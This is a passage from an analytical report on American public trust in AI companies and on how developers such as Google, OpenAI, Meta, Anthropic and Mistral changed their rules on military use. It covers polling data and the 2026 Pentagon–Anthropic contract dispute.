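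Polls taken after the refusal are harder to interpret. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the leaders of AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. The second poll took place about three weeks after the refusal, so some of the rise may be a reaction to it or to the war. But nearly a year separates the two polls, and the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose even more over the same period, from 56% to 70%. Fear for jobs could account for the whole change. The dispute seems to have had little effect on that fear, since YouGov (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs was 63% in mid-February and 64% at the end of March.

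Morning Consult's daily tracking is more useful for timing. Its average net trust score for ten AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to a peak of 12.1 in October, then dropped to 8.5 by April 2026. The decline began about four months before Anthropic's refusal. Laughlin attributes it to a run of bad headlines in late 2025 about layoffs, privacy, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health. The dates make this guess plausible, but Morning Consult did not test it.

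The best evidence on the months after the refusal comes from Annenberg, which interviewed the same 1,241 people before and after the Pentagon announced its agreements with eight technology companies. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country went from 42% to 40%, which is within the margin of error. Opposition to data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, so people's views on AI evidently could change that spring, but the change was over local building. However, Annenberg's first round ran until 20 March, so some respondents had already heard about the dispute when they first answered, and neither question was about trust in companies.

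Views on the pace of AI look equally steady. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, compared with 63% in Pew's February survey. In January, 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. The AP-NORC and Pew figures match partly by chance, because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16% chose it, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Without the undecided, the share choosing "too fast" was 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC. That could be a real decline, or people who would have chosen "not sure" may mostly choose "about right" when they have to pick a speed.

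The total can also stay steady while two groups move in opposite directions, as the party-politics explanation predicts. In 2024 Republicans and Democrats had nearly the same confidence in AI companies. By February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence. Reputation scores from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of well-known companies, also diverged by party. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios 2026).

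Pew's fieldwork ended before the refusal, so Republicans and Democrats had already moved apart when the administration blacklisted Anthropic. The change of president in January 2025 and the industry's closeness to the new administration are likelier causes. Defence contracts may be part of that closeness, but these polls cannot separate them from everything else Democrats dislike about it. Gallup's figures don't fit the pattern neatly. Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group.

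### Trust in particular companies

If defence ties drove trust in each brand, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI should lose trust for their Pentagon work and Anthropic should gain it for its refusal. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May 2026, starting the day after the Pentagon announced its eight agreements. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026) reports the results. Veleonis, which released the survey jointly with co/efficient, is a consultancy on technology and public opinion, so it benefits if companies worry about trust.

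When asked which of eight large technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure, and 10% chose Google, the most for any company. Voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably, by an average of 20 points, and viewed Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI unfavourably, by 20 to 42 points. Three of the four popular companies had just agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, while Anthropic had turned the Pentagon down two months earlier. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was also unpopular, at −33, though less so than OpenAI's Sam Altman, at −51.

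A simpler explanation for the gap is that voters like companies whose products they have used for years. The same voters chose Google for online search (54%) and Apple for phone privacy (34%). Google's small lead on responsible AI may come from voters' familiarity with its search engine.

Morning Consult's tracking shows how each AI brand's net trust changed between April 2025 and April 2026, a period that includes the 2025 Pentagon awards and the first two months after the refusal:

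| Brand | Change in net trust, in points | Developer won a 2025 Pentagon award |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | +6.0 | yes |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | yes |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | no |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | no |
| DeepSeek AI | −1.5 | no |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | yes |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | no |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | no |
| Perplexity AI | −5.4 | no |
| xAI | −5.5 | yes |

Trust in the four brands whose developers won military contracts barely changed on average, while trust in the other six fell by 2.3 points. This doesn't show that military contracts help, because the four include both the largest gain, for Google's Gemini, and the largest loss. But a strong penalty for defence work would be hard to reconcile with this table.

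Anthropic gained 1.4 points over the twelve months, while OpenAI, which signed with the Pentagon instead, lost 2.2. These changes are consistent with the refusal having mattered, but they are small, and Morning Consult's monthly samples can be as small as 700 people per brand. The refusal also came ten months into the period, so Anthropic's gain may have come before it.

Most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic. In March and April 2026, when publicity about the dispute was at its height, 73% of Morning Consult's respondents either did not know whether they trusted the company or had no opinion, while 17% trusted it and 9% did not. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), of 1,690 adults, 90% had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude. Such awareness figures may be somewhat too high, because when researchers at Caltech (2026) asked registered voters in March which technology companies they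 knew, some said they were aware of Moros, a fictional company included in the question.

This is why polls of the same company in the same spring disagree so badly:

- Morning Consult's figures put Anthropic at about +8.
- co/efficient's voters put it at −20 or worse.
- Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), by a climate campaign group, has it at −5, with only 8% favourable.
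- The Axios Harris ranking has it 15th among the 100 most visible brands, which is a very good reputation.

The pollsters asked different people different questions, and some may have pushed harder for an answer from respondents who hardly knew the company. If the people rating a company in the Harris ranking already know it well, they could easily admire one that most voters have never thought about. The public's apparent verdict on Anthropic's stand therefore depends on which of these numbers is quoted.

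Brand trust therefore gives little support to the idea that defence ties drive distrust among the general public, though it leaves open whether those ties matter to people who know about them. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), people praised Anthropic's refusal after the pollster described it to them. In Spence's terms, a costly signal cannot influence people who never see it, and people can miss a contract on a classified network about as easily as the refusal of one.

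### Other countries

Distrust of AI companies varies widely by country. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT's net trust score in 28 countries. In April 2026 it was 80.4 in Nigeria, 72.5 in India and 55.5 in Brazil, but 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain, 6.7 in Australia and 3.0 in Canada. Wealth seems to matter at least as much as language. Laughlin concludes that distrust is a problem of the English-speaking developed world, but the Netherlands (10.0) and Sweden (10.5) scored lower than Britain, and France, Japan, Italy and Germany were all within four points of the United States.

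Nigerians and Canadians are rating the same company with the same Pentagon contracts, so the contracts cannot by themselves explain a gap of 77 points. People in some countries may not know about them. Britain is a better comparison because news of the dispute in English is as easy to follow there as in America. ChatGPT's score rose by 4.6 points in Britain in the year to April 2026, while it fell by 1.4 in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia. An American military scandal should have had roughly the same effect in all four countries.

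Levels of trust are harder to compare between countries than changes in trust, because people in some countries are more inclined to give high scores to anything. Online surveys in poorer countries also tend to reach richer, better-connected people, who in America are the most likely to trust AI. Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands was 23.7 among Americans earning over $100,000 and 7.8 among those earning under $50,000. Nigerians' enthusiasm may therefore partly reflect which Nigerians answered the survey.

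### Why one-off polls cannot settle the cause

A person who ticks "threatens jobs" agrees that this is a fault of AI companies, but may not have lost trust because of it. Someone may distrust the companies for a vaguer reason, such as disliking their executives, and then agree with every respectable complaint the survey lists. This would explain why so many of Morning Consult's complaints got nearly the same score. The Harris Poll (2026) interprets its own reputation data similarly, arguing that people now judge AI companies by who benefits, who is harmed and whose interests the company seems to serve. Defence work could contribute to that general judgement without any respondent naming it.

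Correlations between trust and use don't show which causes the other. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in the information it provides, compared with 20% of people who never used it. Familiarity may build confidence, as NORC suggests, but people who distrust AI also have a good reason not to use it. Over the past two years, chatbot use has risen sharply while confidence in the companies, by Pew's measure, has not changed, which is evidence against the idea that use alone would raise trust in them.

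Surveys also miss people who refuse to answer. Even Pew, among the most careful pollsters, has a cumulative response rate of 3% across all stages of recruitment. It weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, party and other characteristics, but it has no population figures for how willing people are to trust strangers with their opinions. If people who distrust institutions also avoid pollsters, the true level of distrust is higher than any of these figures.

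Timing makes the effect of defence ties on trust harder to isolate than that of most other causes. In the first half of 2026, Americans heard about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, a war, layoffs and data centres in their towns, so a poll taken in May reflects all of them together. To measure the effect of the contracts alone, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after the news and ask which stories they had heard, or run a survey experiment that tells only half the respondents about a contract.

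## How developers' rules on military work changed, 2018 to 2026

Not every AI developer once refused to work with armies, though headlines about lifted bans give that impression. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark was asked about firms that had once broadly ruled out military work. Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, said "Boy oh boy has that changed". He is right about OpenAI and Meta, which had banned all military use. Google had ruled out only weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and Anthropic had banned weapons work. xAI and Mistral do not appear to have ruled out anything, and if so, they could not have lost trust by breaking a promise about military work.

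The main changes in wording were these:

| Developer and date | Rule before | Rule after | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" uses and no "weapons development" | No harming people, with "develop or use weapons" as an example | A news site noticed |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Same usage policy for governments as for other customers | Selected agencies may use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | The company announced it |
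| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare" uses | Same ban, but not for US agencies and contractors, or later for allies | The company announced the access and left out the ban |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight, and a weighing of benefits against risks | The company announced new principles and left out what it had removed |
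| Anthropic, by January 2026 | Cyber threat analysis only | Offensive cyber operations allowed for the Pentagon | An unnamed source, then a court record |

### Google's weapons pledge of 2018

Google wrote its rule on weapons to end a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to find and track objects in drone footage. Google was a subcontractor, and thousands of its employees objected to the work. The company decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. On the same page, it promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

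*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) was a fair headline. The principal purpose of software that picks out vehicles in drone footage is analysis, so Google could have argued that the pledge allowed its work on Maven. Even so, Google dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

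Google soon returned to military work. The Future of Life Institute has compiled a chronology of military work by nine developers, and warns that some entries rest on contested press reports. In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military, and in 2022 Google won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. These deals were mostly for general-purpose computing, so they did not clearly break Google's weapons pledge, but Google was a substantial military supplier well before it dropped the pledge.

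### 2024: a deletion and two sets of exceptions

OpenAI had the plainest ban on military use, and it removed the ban without announcing the removal. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days after OpenAI rewrote its policy page on 10 January. In its changelog, OpenAI described the edit as making the policy clearer and more specific to each service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*.

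When reporters asked for its reasons, OpenAI said it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had not been clear whether the word "military" in the old policy ruled out such work. This is the best argument that the old rules were too blunt, since a company shouldn't have to refuse to help patch widely used software because the Pentagon is paying. But an exception for defensive work would have solved that problem, and OpenAI deleted the word instead. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a ban on weapons alone left room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense.

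OpenAI quietly narrowed its restrictions when it dropped its ban on military use. It may also have committed a minor breach of the ban beforehand, because within days of dropping it the company described its DARPA work as already under way. The Intercept had asked the year before whether OpenAI would enforce the ban against the military, and the company would not answer.

OpenAI was more open afterwards. In October 2024 it published its approach to national security, on the same day the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. In December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of drones and missiles, to improve systems that defend against hostile drones. The partnership was awkward given OpenAI's remaining ban on developing or using weapons, because most people would call a system that brings down drones a weapon, even if it hurts nobody.

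Anthropic took a different approach and revised its rules openly, stating both what had changed and what had not. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published in June 2024, it announced that it had written exceptions into its contracts with carefully selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military action. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

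In November, Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement, also involving Amazon, that let US intelligence and defence agencies use Claude inside Palantir's software. They listed uses such as processing large volumes of data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities". The announcement fits the June exceptions if the work is intelligence analysis, but fits less well if the decisions are about whom to strike. The list is general enough to cover both.

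In the same month, Meta made its Llama models available for American defence work. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named Lockheed Martin, Anduril, Palantir and Booz Allen among the partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, but Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that China and others were racing to build their own open models, and that democracies would be better off if the world's standard were American.

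He did not mention that Llama's acceptable use policy prohibited military use. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* described the move as an exception to that policy, and Meta never rewrote the ban. A copy of the later Llama 4 policy on ScanCode LicenseDB still bars "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In September 2025, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* extended access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already had it.

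Meta's rule therefore now depends on whose army someone belongs to, where it used to depend on what they did with the model. A French officer may use the model in ways that the published policy forbids to a Brazilian officer. Meta announced the access openly, but anyone who reads only the policy will misunderstand what Meta allows. The work has also moved closer to combat. Meta and Anduril are developing headsets for the US Army that draw on Llama, and the Future of Life Institute's chronology describes a plan for soldiers to order drone strikes by voice and eye movement, with approval from the chain of command.

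### Google removes the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its whole list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, introduced three new principles of innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. They did not mention that the weapons pledge had gone, as Bicheno (2025) pointed out at the time in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*.

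Google's 2025 principles call for human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called that reference "almost meaningless" compared with the old commitment. The criticism goes a little too far, because Google still has to weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. The 2018 principles applied the same test to potentially harmful technologies in general but banned weapons outright. The 2025 principles apply it to weapons too, so Google could approve a weapons project if it judged the benefits large enough.

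Hassabis gave his reasons ten days later, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that capable models were now widely available, that "Western democratic values" were under threat, and that Google's own values had not changed. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. His specific examples were defence against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. Google's 2018 principles had expressly allowed cybersecurity work for the military and did not rule out defence against biological attacks, so these examples don't explain why Google needed to remove the weapons clause.

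If he is right that the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, one company's refusal achieves little, but it also does little harm to national defence.

Google quietly withdrew its pledge not to build AI weapons, though there is no public evidence that it built one while the pledge stood. It had reserved the right to change its commitments, since a later edition of its *AI Principles* ended the list with a warning that it "may evolve" as the company gained experience. But people who took "we will not" as permanent were reading it in the ordinary way, and Google had told them in 2018 that the principles were concrete standards that would affect business decisions. It is harder to judge whether Google kept an older commitment. When it bought DeepMind in 2014, the terms reportedly kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. Gemini, which Google DeepMind makes, now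 runs on military networks. Without the text of those terms, outsiders can't tell whether they lapsed or the parties agreed to drop them.

### Contracts without limits of the company's own

By July 2025, when four developers won Pentagon awards of up to $200 million each, their own rules allowed all of them to accept. The awards were two-year prototype agreements, which are exempt from much of ordinary procurement law. OpenAI had announced a $200 million Pentagon contract a month earlier, and this appears to be the same money. xAI had not needed to revise its rules. It launched a range of products for government on the day of the awards, and in December it agreed to put Grok on a Pentagon platform open to about three million military and civilian staff.

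xAI is therefore a useful test of the theory that broken promises drive distrust. In Morning Consult's tracking its trust score fell further than any other brand's, although it had no promise on military work to break. Grok's antisemitic outputs are a likelier cause.

The companies attributed their change of policy to geopolitics, but they also had a commercial motive. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms before any of the companies dropped its ban. He found that they already saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but disliked its slow, rigid contracting. He recommended wider use of the flexible type of agreement that the four developers later signed. Bowne was a serving officer in the US armed forces, and firms willing to answer his questions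 may have been friendlier to the Pentagon than most.

Anthropic's rules changed again that autumn, this time without an announcement. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing one unnamed source, reported in October that the company planned to let customers such as the Pentagon carry out cyber operations with a human in the loop. Under the plan, Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, in addition to analysing it, and produce material for war games and military training. Anthropic did not respond to Axios. The California court's order later confirmed the change on cyber operations.

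Anthropic narrowed its rules quietly, as OpenAI did in 2024. Anthropic's change is worse in one respect, because its public page on exceptions still lists "the design or use of weapons" among the remaining bans. In February 2026 the company refused the Pentagon's terms to keep two limits, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. It would hardly have needed to insist on that limit if the broader ban had applied to the Pentagon. Anthropic updated the page three weeks after the refusal, but readers would not guess from it that the broader ban seems not to cover the Pentagon.

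The eight agreements of May 2026 for the Pentagon's classified networks completed the shift, four months after Hegseth promised to use AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already shared the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract with Google, so for them the agreements added to existing business. For Google the change was larger, because Gemini would handle classified government work for the first time. In 2018 the company had told the public that it would not build any weapons. It now states that it supports a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

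### Developers outside the United States

Mistral also supplies armed forces, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, is unusually frank about it. In February 2025 the company partnered with Helsing, a German maker of strike drones, to develop models that help defence platforms interpret their surroundings and communicate with their operators. It then reached agreements with the armed forces of Singapore, Luxembourg and France, and in May 2026 it entered a five-year partnership with Airbus that includes Airbus's defence business. Defence makes up 10–15% of Mistral's revenue.

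Mensch holds that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy than a supplier to decide how it uses a model, and that the supplier's responsibility is to choose its customers. He has indicated that small Mistral models could go into drones and autonomous weapons. Mistral has broken no promise here, and the public knows roughly where it stands. Europeans who want to depend less on American suppliers have a reason to welcome the work, but Mistral's consistency would not reassure someone who objects to autonomous weapons.

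Chinese developers dispute whether they have military ties. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its trade blacklist in January 2025, saying the company had advanced China's military modernisation. Z.ai replied that the decision had no factual basis. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations against American targets. The newspaper could not verify the claim, and Alibaba called it completely false. Alibaba did co-found a satellite-navigation company with the state arms maker Norinco in 2015, which shows a link to the defence industry but not support for military operations.

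DeepSeek did not respond to questions. Norinco has shown an autonomous military vehicle powered by a DeepSeek model, and People's Liberation Army hospitals use the company's technology. Neither use requires DeepSeek's cooperation, since anyone can download its models. An American official alleged that DeepSeek had given the Chinese military more than its public models, which would be a real tie if shown. Most of these accusations come from a government competing with China over AI, and the companies denying them could lose foreign customers. Public evidence is too thin to settle most of the accusations.

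These allegations about the vehicle and the hospitals still matter to the American argument that "democracies should lead", which is persuasive to the extent that rival armies will use AI whatever American companies do. The allegations suggest that rival armies will, but they don't show which limits a democracy's own suppliers should keep.

### How Microsoft learned of a breach

A usage policy protects people only if the supplier finds out when a customer breaks it. In 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). The clearest military case so far involves Microsoft's cloud and AI services.

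In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier, Microsoft had published a review that found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. After the Guardian's report it commissioned a second review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry and kept its other Israeli contracts.

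Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not get because it does not read its customers' content. Microsoft has one of the world's largest compliance departments and ran the servers in its own data centres, but it learned of the breach from journalists. It then acted, which shows that terms of service can restrain an army. But its second review succeeded because someone had told it where to look. On a classified network, such a leak would be a crime, and a supplier that had signed away its veto could do little with the information.

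### What "safety" came to mean

Critics of the new rules argue that the companies changed what they mean by safety. Heidy Khlaaf, then at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, made an early version of this case to The Intercept in January 2024. She said OpenAI's old policy ruled out weapons development and warfare, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law, which permits a good deal of both. Because language models are biased and make things up, she argued, using them in war would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths, whether or not anyone broke a law. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, said the remaining wording was too vague to show how OpenAI would enforce it.

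Engineers of nuclear plants and defence systems have to show that a system meets a level of risk that was fixed in advance and accepted by society. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have replaced this standard with looser tests of their own, and have used the supposed arms race and speculative catastrophes to justify deploying models that would fail the older standard. They present their case as a defence of national security because, in their view, military buyers end up with less reliable equipment.

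The safety frameworks partly support this. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. Meta's and xAI's categories are similar. None of these frameworks has a category for a model that misidentifies a target, so a developer could keep every commitment in its framework while supplying a system that regularly mistakes a school for a barracks. Such a company may be truthful when it says that safety comes first, but mean a different kind of safety from the one most listeners have in mind.

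The claim that military standards have fallen is harder to establish. The Pentagon does its own testing, and much of it is not public. A model that makes mistakes could still make fewer than an exhausted analyst, and critics would need error rates for both to show otherwise. But they have a point about the burden of proof, which in safety engineering falls on whoever wants to deploy the system. Anthropic accepted that burden for one use when it refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons because today's models "are simply not reliable enough". It has not publicly explained why the same unreliability is acceptable when a human approves the target from a list the model drew up.

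The other side's strongest reply is about who has authority over military decisions. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Wei and Shu (2026) argue that a supplier can shape these decisions, even with no bad intent, by building refusals into a model, updating it or threatening to withdraw it. They want the state to control the limits, the logs and the final approval, and to treat any company's model as replaceable. This would address the worry about unelected suppliers, but it would address Khlaaf's concern only if the state's limits included a standard of reliability and someone outside the chain of command could check that the military met it.

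## The 2026 dispute over military limits, and the use of AI models in the Iran war

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on military AI, and specifically over two clauses in a contract. The dispute led to two lawsuits, which put emails between the two sides into a court record and required officials to explain themselves in sworn declarations. The military's use of Claude in the Iran war, which began the day after the break between the two sides, is much less well documented.

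### How the talks broke down

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December to early March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

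Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons could lapse if AI models became reliable enough. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, conceded that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's models make too many mistakes, and said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make them more reliable. His main objection to surveillance would apply even to a perfect model. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, so a promise to obey the law would not stop it from using AI to assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life.

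US forces' capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 made relations worse. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, reports that the dispute came to a head after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identify that operation as Maduro's capture. According to Michael's sworn account, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use while talking to a company that sells the military operational software.

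The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop Claude's use in the operation, and the government doesn't dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon he didn't object to that use. The record therefore establishes only that someone at Anthropic asked a third party a question, and it doesn't show what Claude did in the operation.

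On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to obtain Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other by treating Anthropic as a danger and Claude as essential.

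### The ban and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors not to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have barred contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

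The written justification came later. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe he saw the company as a saboteur when he wrote that, though he may have seen it as a difficult supplier about to give in.

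The letter was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He had an interest in reassuring them, but the government's lawyers later described the designation's legal effect similarly.

Anthropic's refusal looks like a costly signal, and the cost was foreseeable. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Over a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Anthropic had reason to estimate high because it was suing for relief, and the government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. But the judge had blocked the measures by then, so the growth is weak evidence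 of what they would have done.

Anthropic survived the dispute and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei could not have counted on that in February, when Hegseth had just threatened him with consequences if he refused. Refusing under such a threat is better evidence of sincerity than quietly declining to bid for a contract, but it is evidence about only two uses, because the company had already offered to give up most of its other restrictions.

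### OpenAI's contract, hours later

Sam Altman announced late that Friday that OpenAI would supply the Pentagon's classified network. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) quotes him as saying that the deal reflected the company's principles, which require "human responsibility for the use of force". He later called the deal "definitely rushed". Biddle found a document showing that OpenAI had agreed on 6 February to an expanded version of its 2025 contract, so the two sides were already well into negotiations before the announcement.

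OpenAI presented its deal as an attempt to calm the dispute. It said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated. It also claimed that its contract had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the protections "safety theater" and described much of OpenAI's and the Pentagon's messaging as lies. Each company was defending its own decision at a rival's expense, so the wording of the terms is better evidence than either company's description.

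Critics soon noticed that OpenAI's published terms left room for domestic surveillance, and on 2 March the company announced additional language. On 3 March Axios reported that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not signed it. When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for specific contract language, a spokesperson sent only links to Altman's earlier statements.

### What each set of terms would stop

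Neither company has published its whole contract. The comparison below draws on the clauses OpenAI released, Amodei's refusal and the California court's findings.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
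| Autonomous weapons | None that select and attack targets without a human | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other automated decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes decisions where the same rules require a human's approval |
| Policing inside the United States | No separate limit | Only as far as the law on military policing allows |
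| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | New agreement needed, according to OpenAI |
| Means of checking | None after delivery | OpenAI's own safety software, cloud delivery and cleared staff |

If the Pentagon bought the phone-location records of ten million Americans and asked a model to work out who attends protests, it would cross Anthropic's red line. OpenAI's original wording ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, so a government lawyer could have argued that this monitoring was constrained and therefore allowed.

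The March wording closes most of this gap. It names commercially acquired data, and on paper it is broader than Anthropic's line because it covers all domestic surveillance, not only mass surveillance. It might therefore protect a single person whom Anthropic's line would not. However, it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so an analyst who searched for foreigners and also swept up Americans might not breach it. Lawyers could also argue about whether "consistent with applicable laws" adds a limit or takes one away. The two new clauses OpenAI published do not include the promise about agencies such as the NSA, which OpenAI describes as something the Pentagon affirmed.

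A commander might give a group of drones standing permission to find and attack targets in a certain area. Anthropic's terms forbid this outright. OpenAI's terms forbid it only where a law or policy requires human control, so the company relies mainly on cloud delivery to prevent it. That is an obstacle for a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but a drone with a working link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

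OpenAI also argues that its contract fixes the current rules on surveillance and weapons, so later changes to those rules could not loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires", without a date.

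In a third use, a model sifts intelligence and proposes buildings to bomb, and an officer approves each one. This is closest to what news organisations have reported from Iran, and neither company's terms forbid it.

### The Pentagon's case

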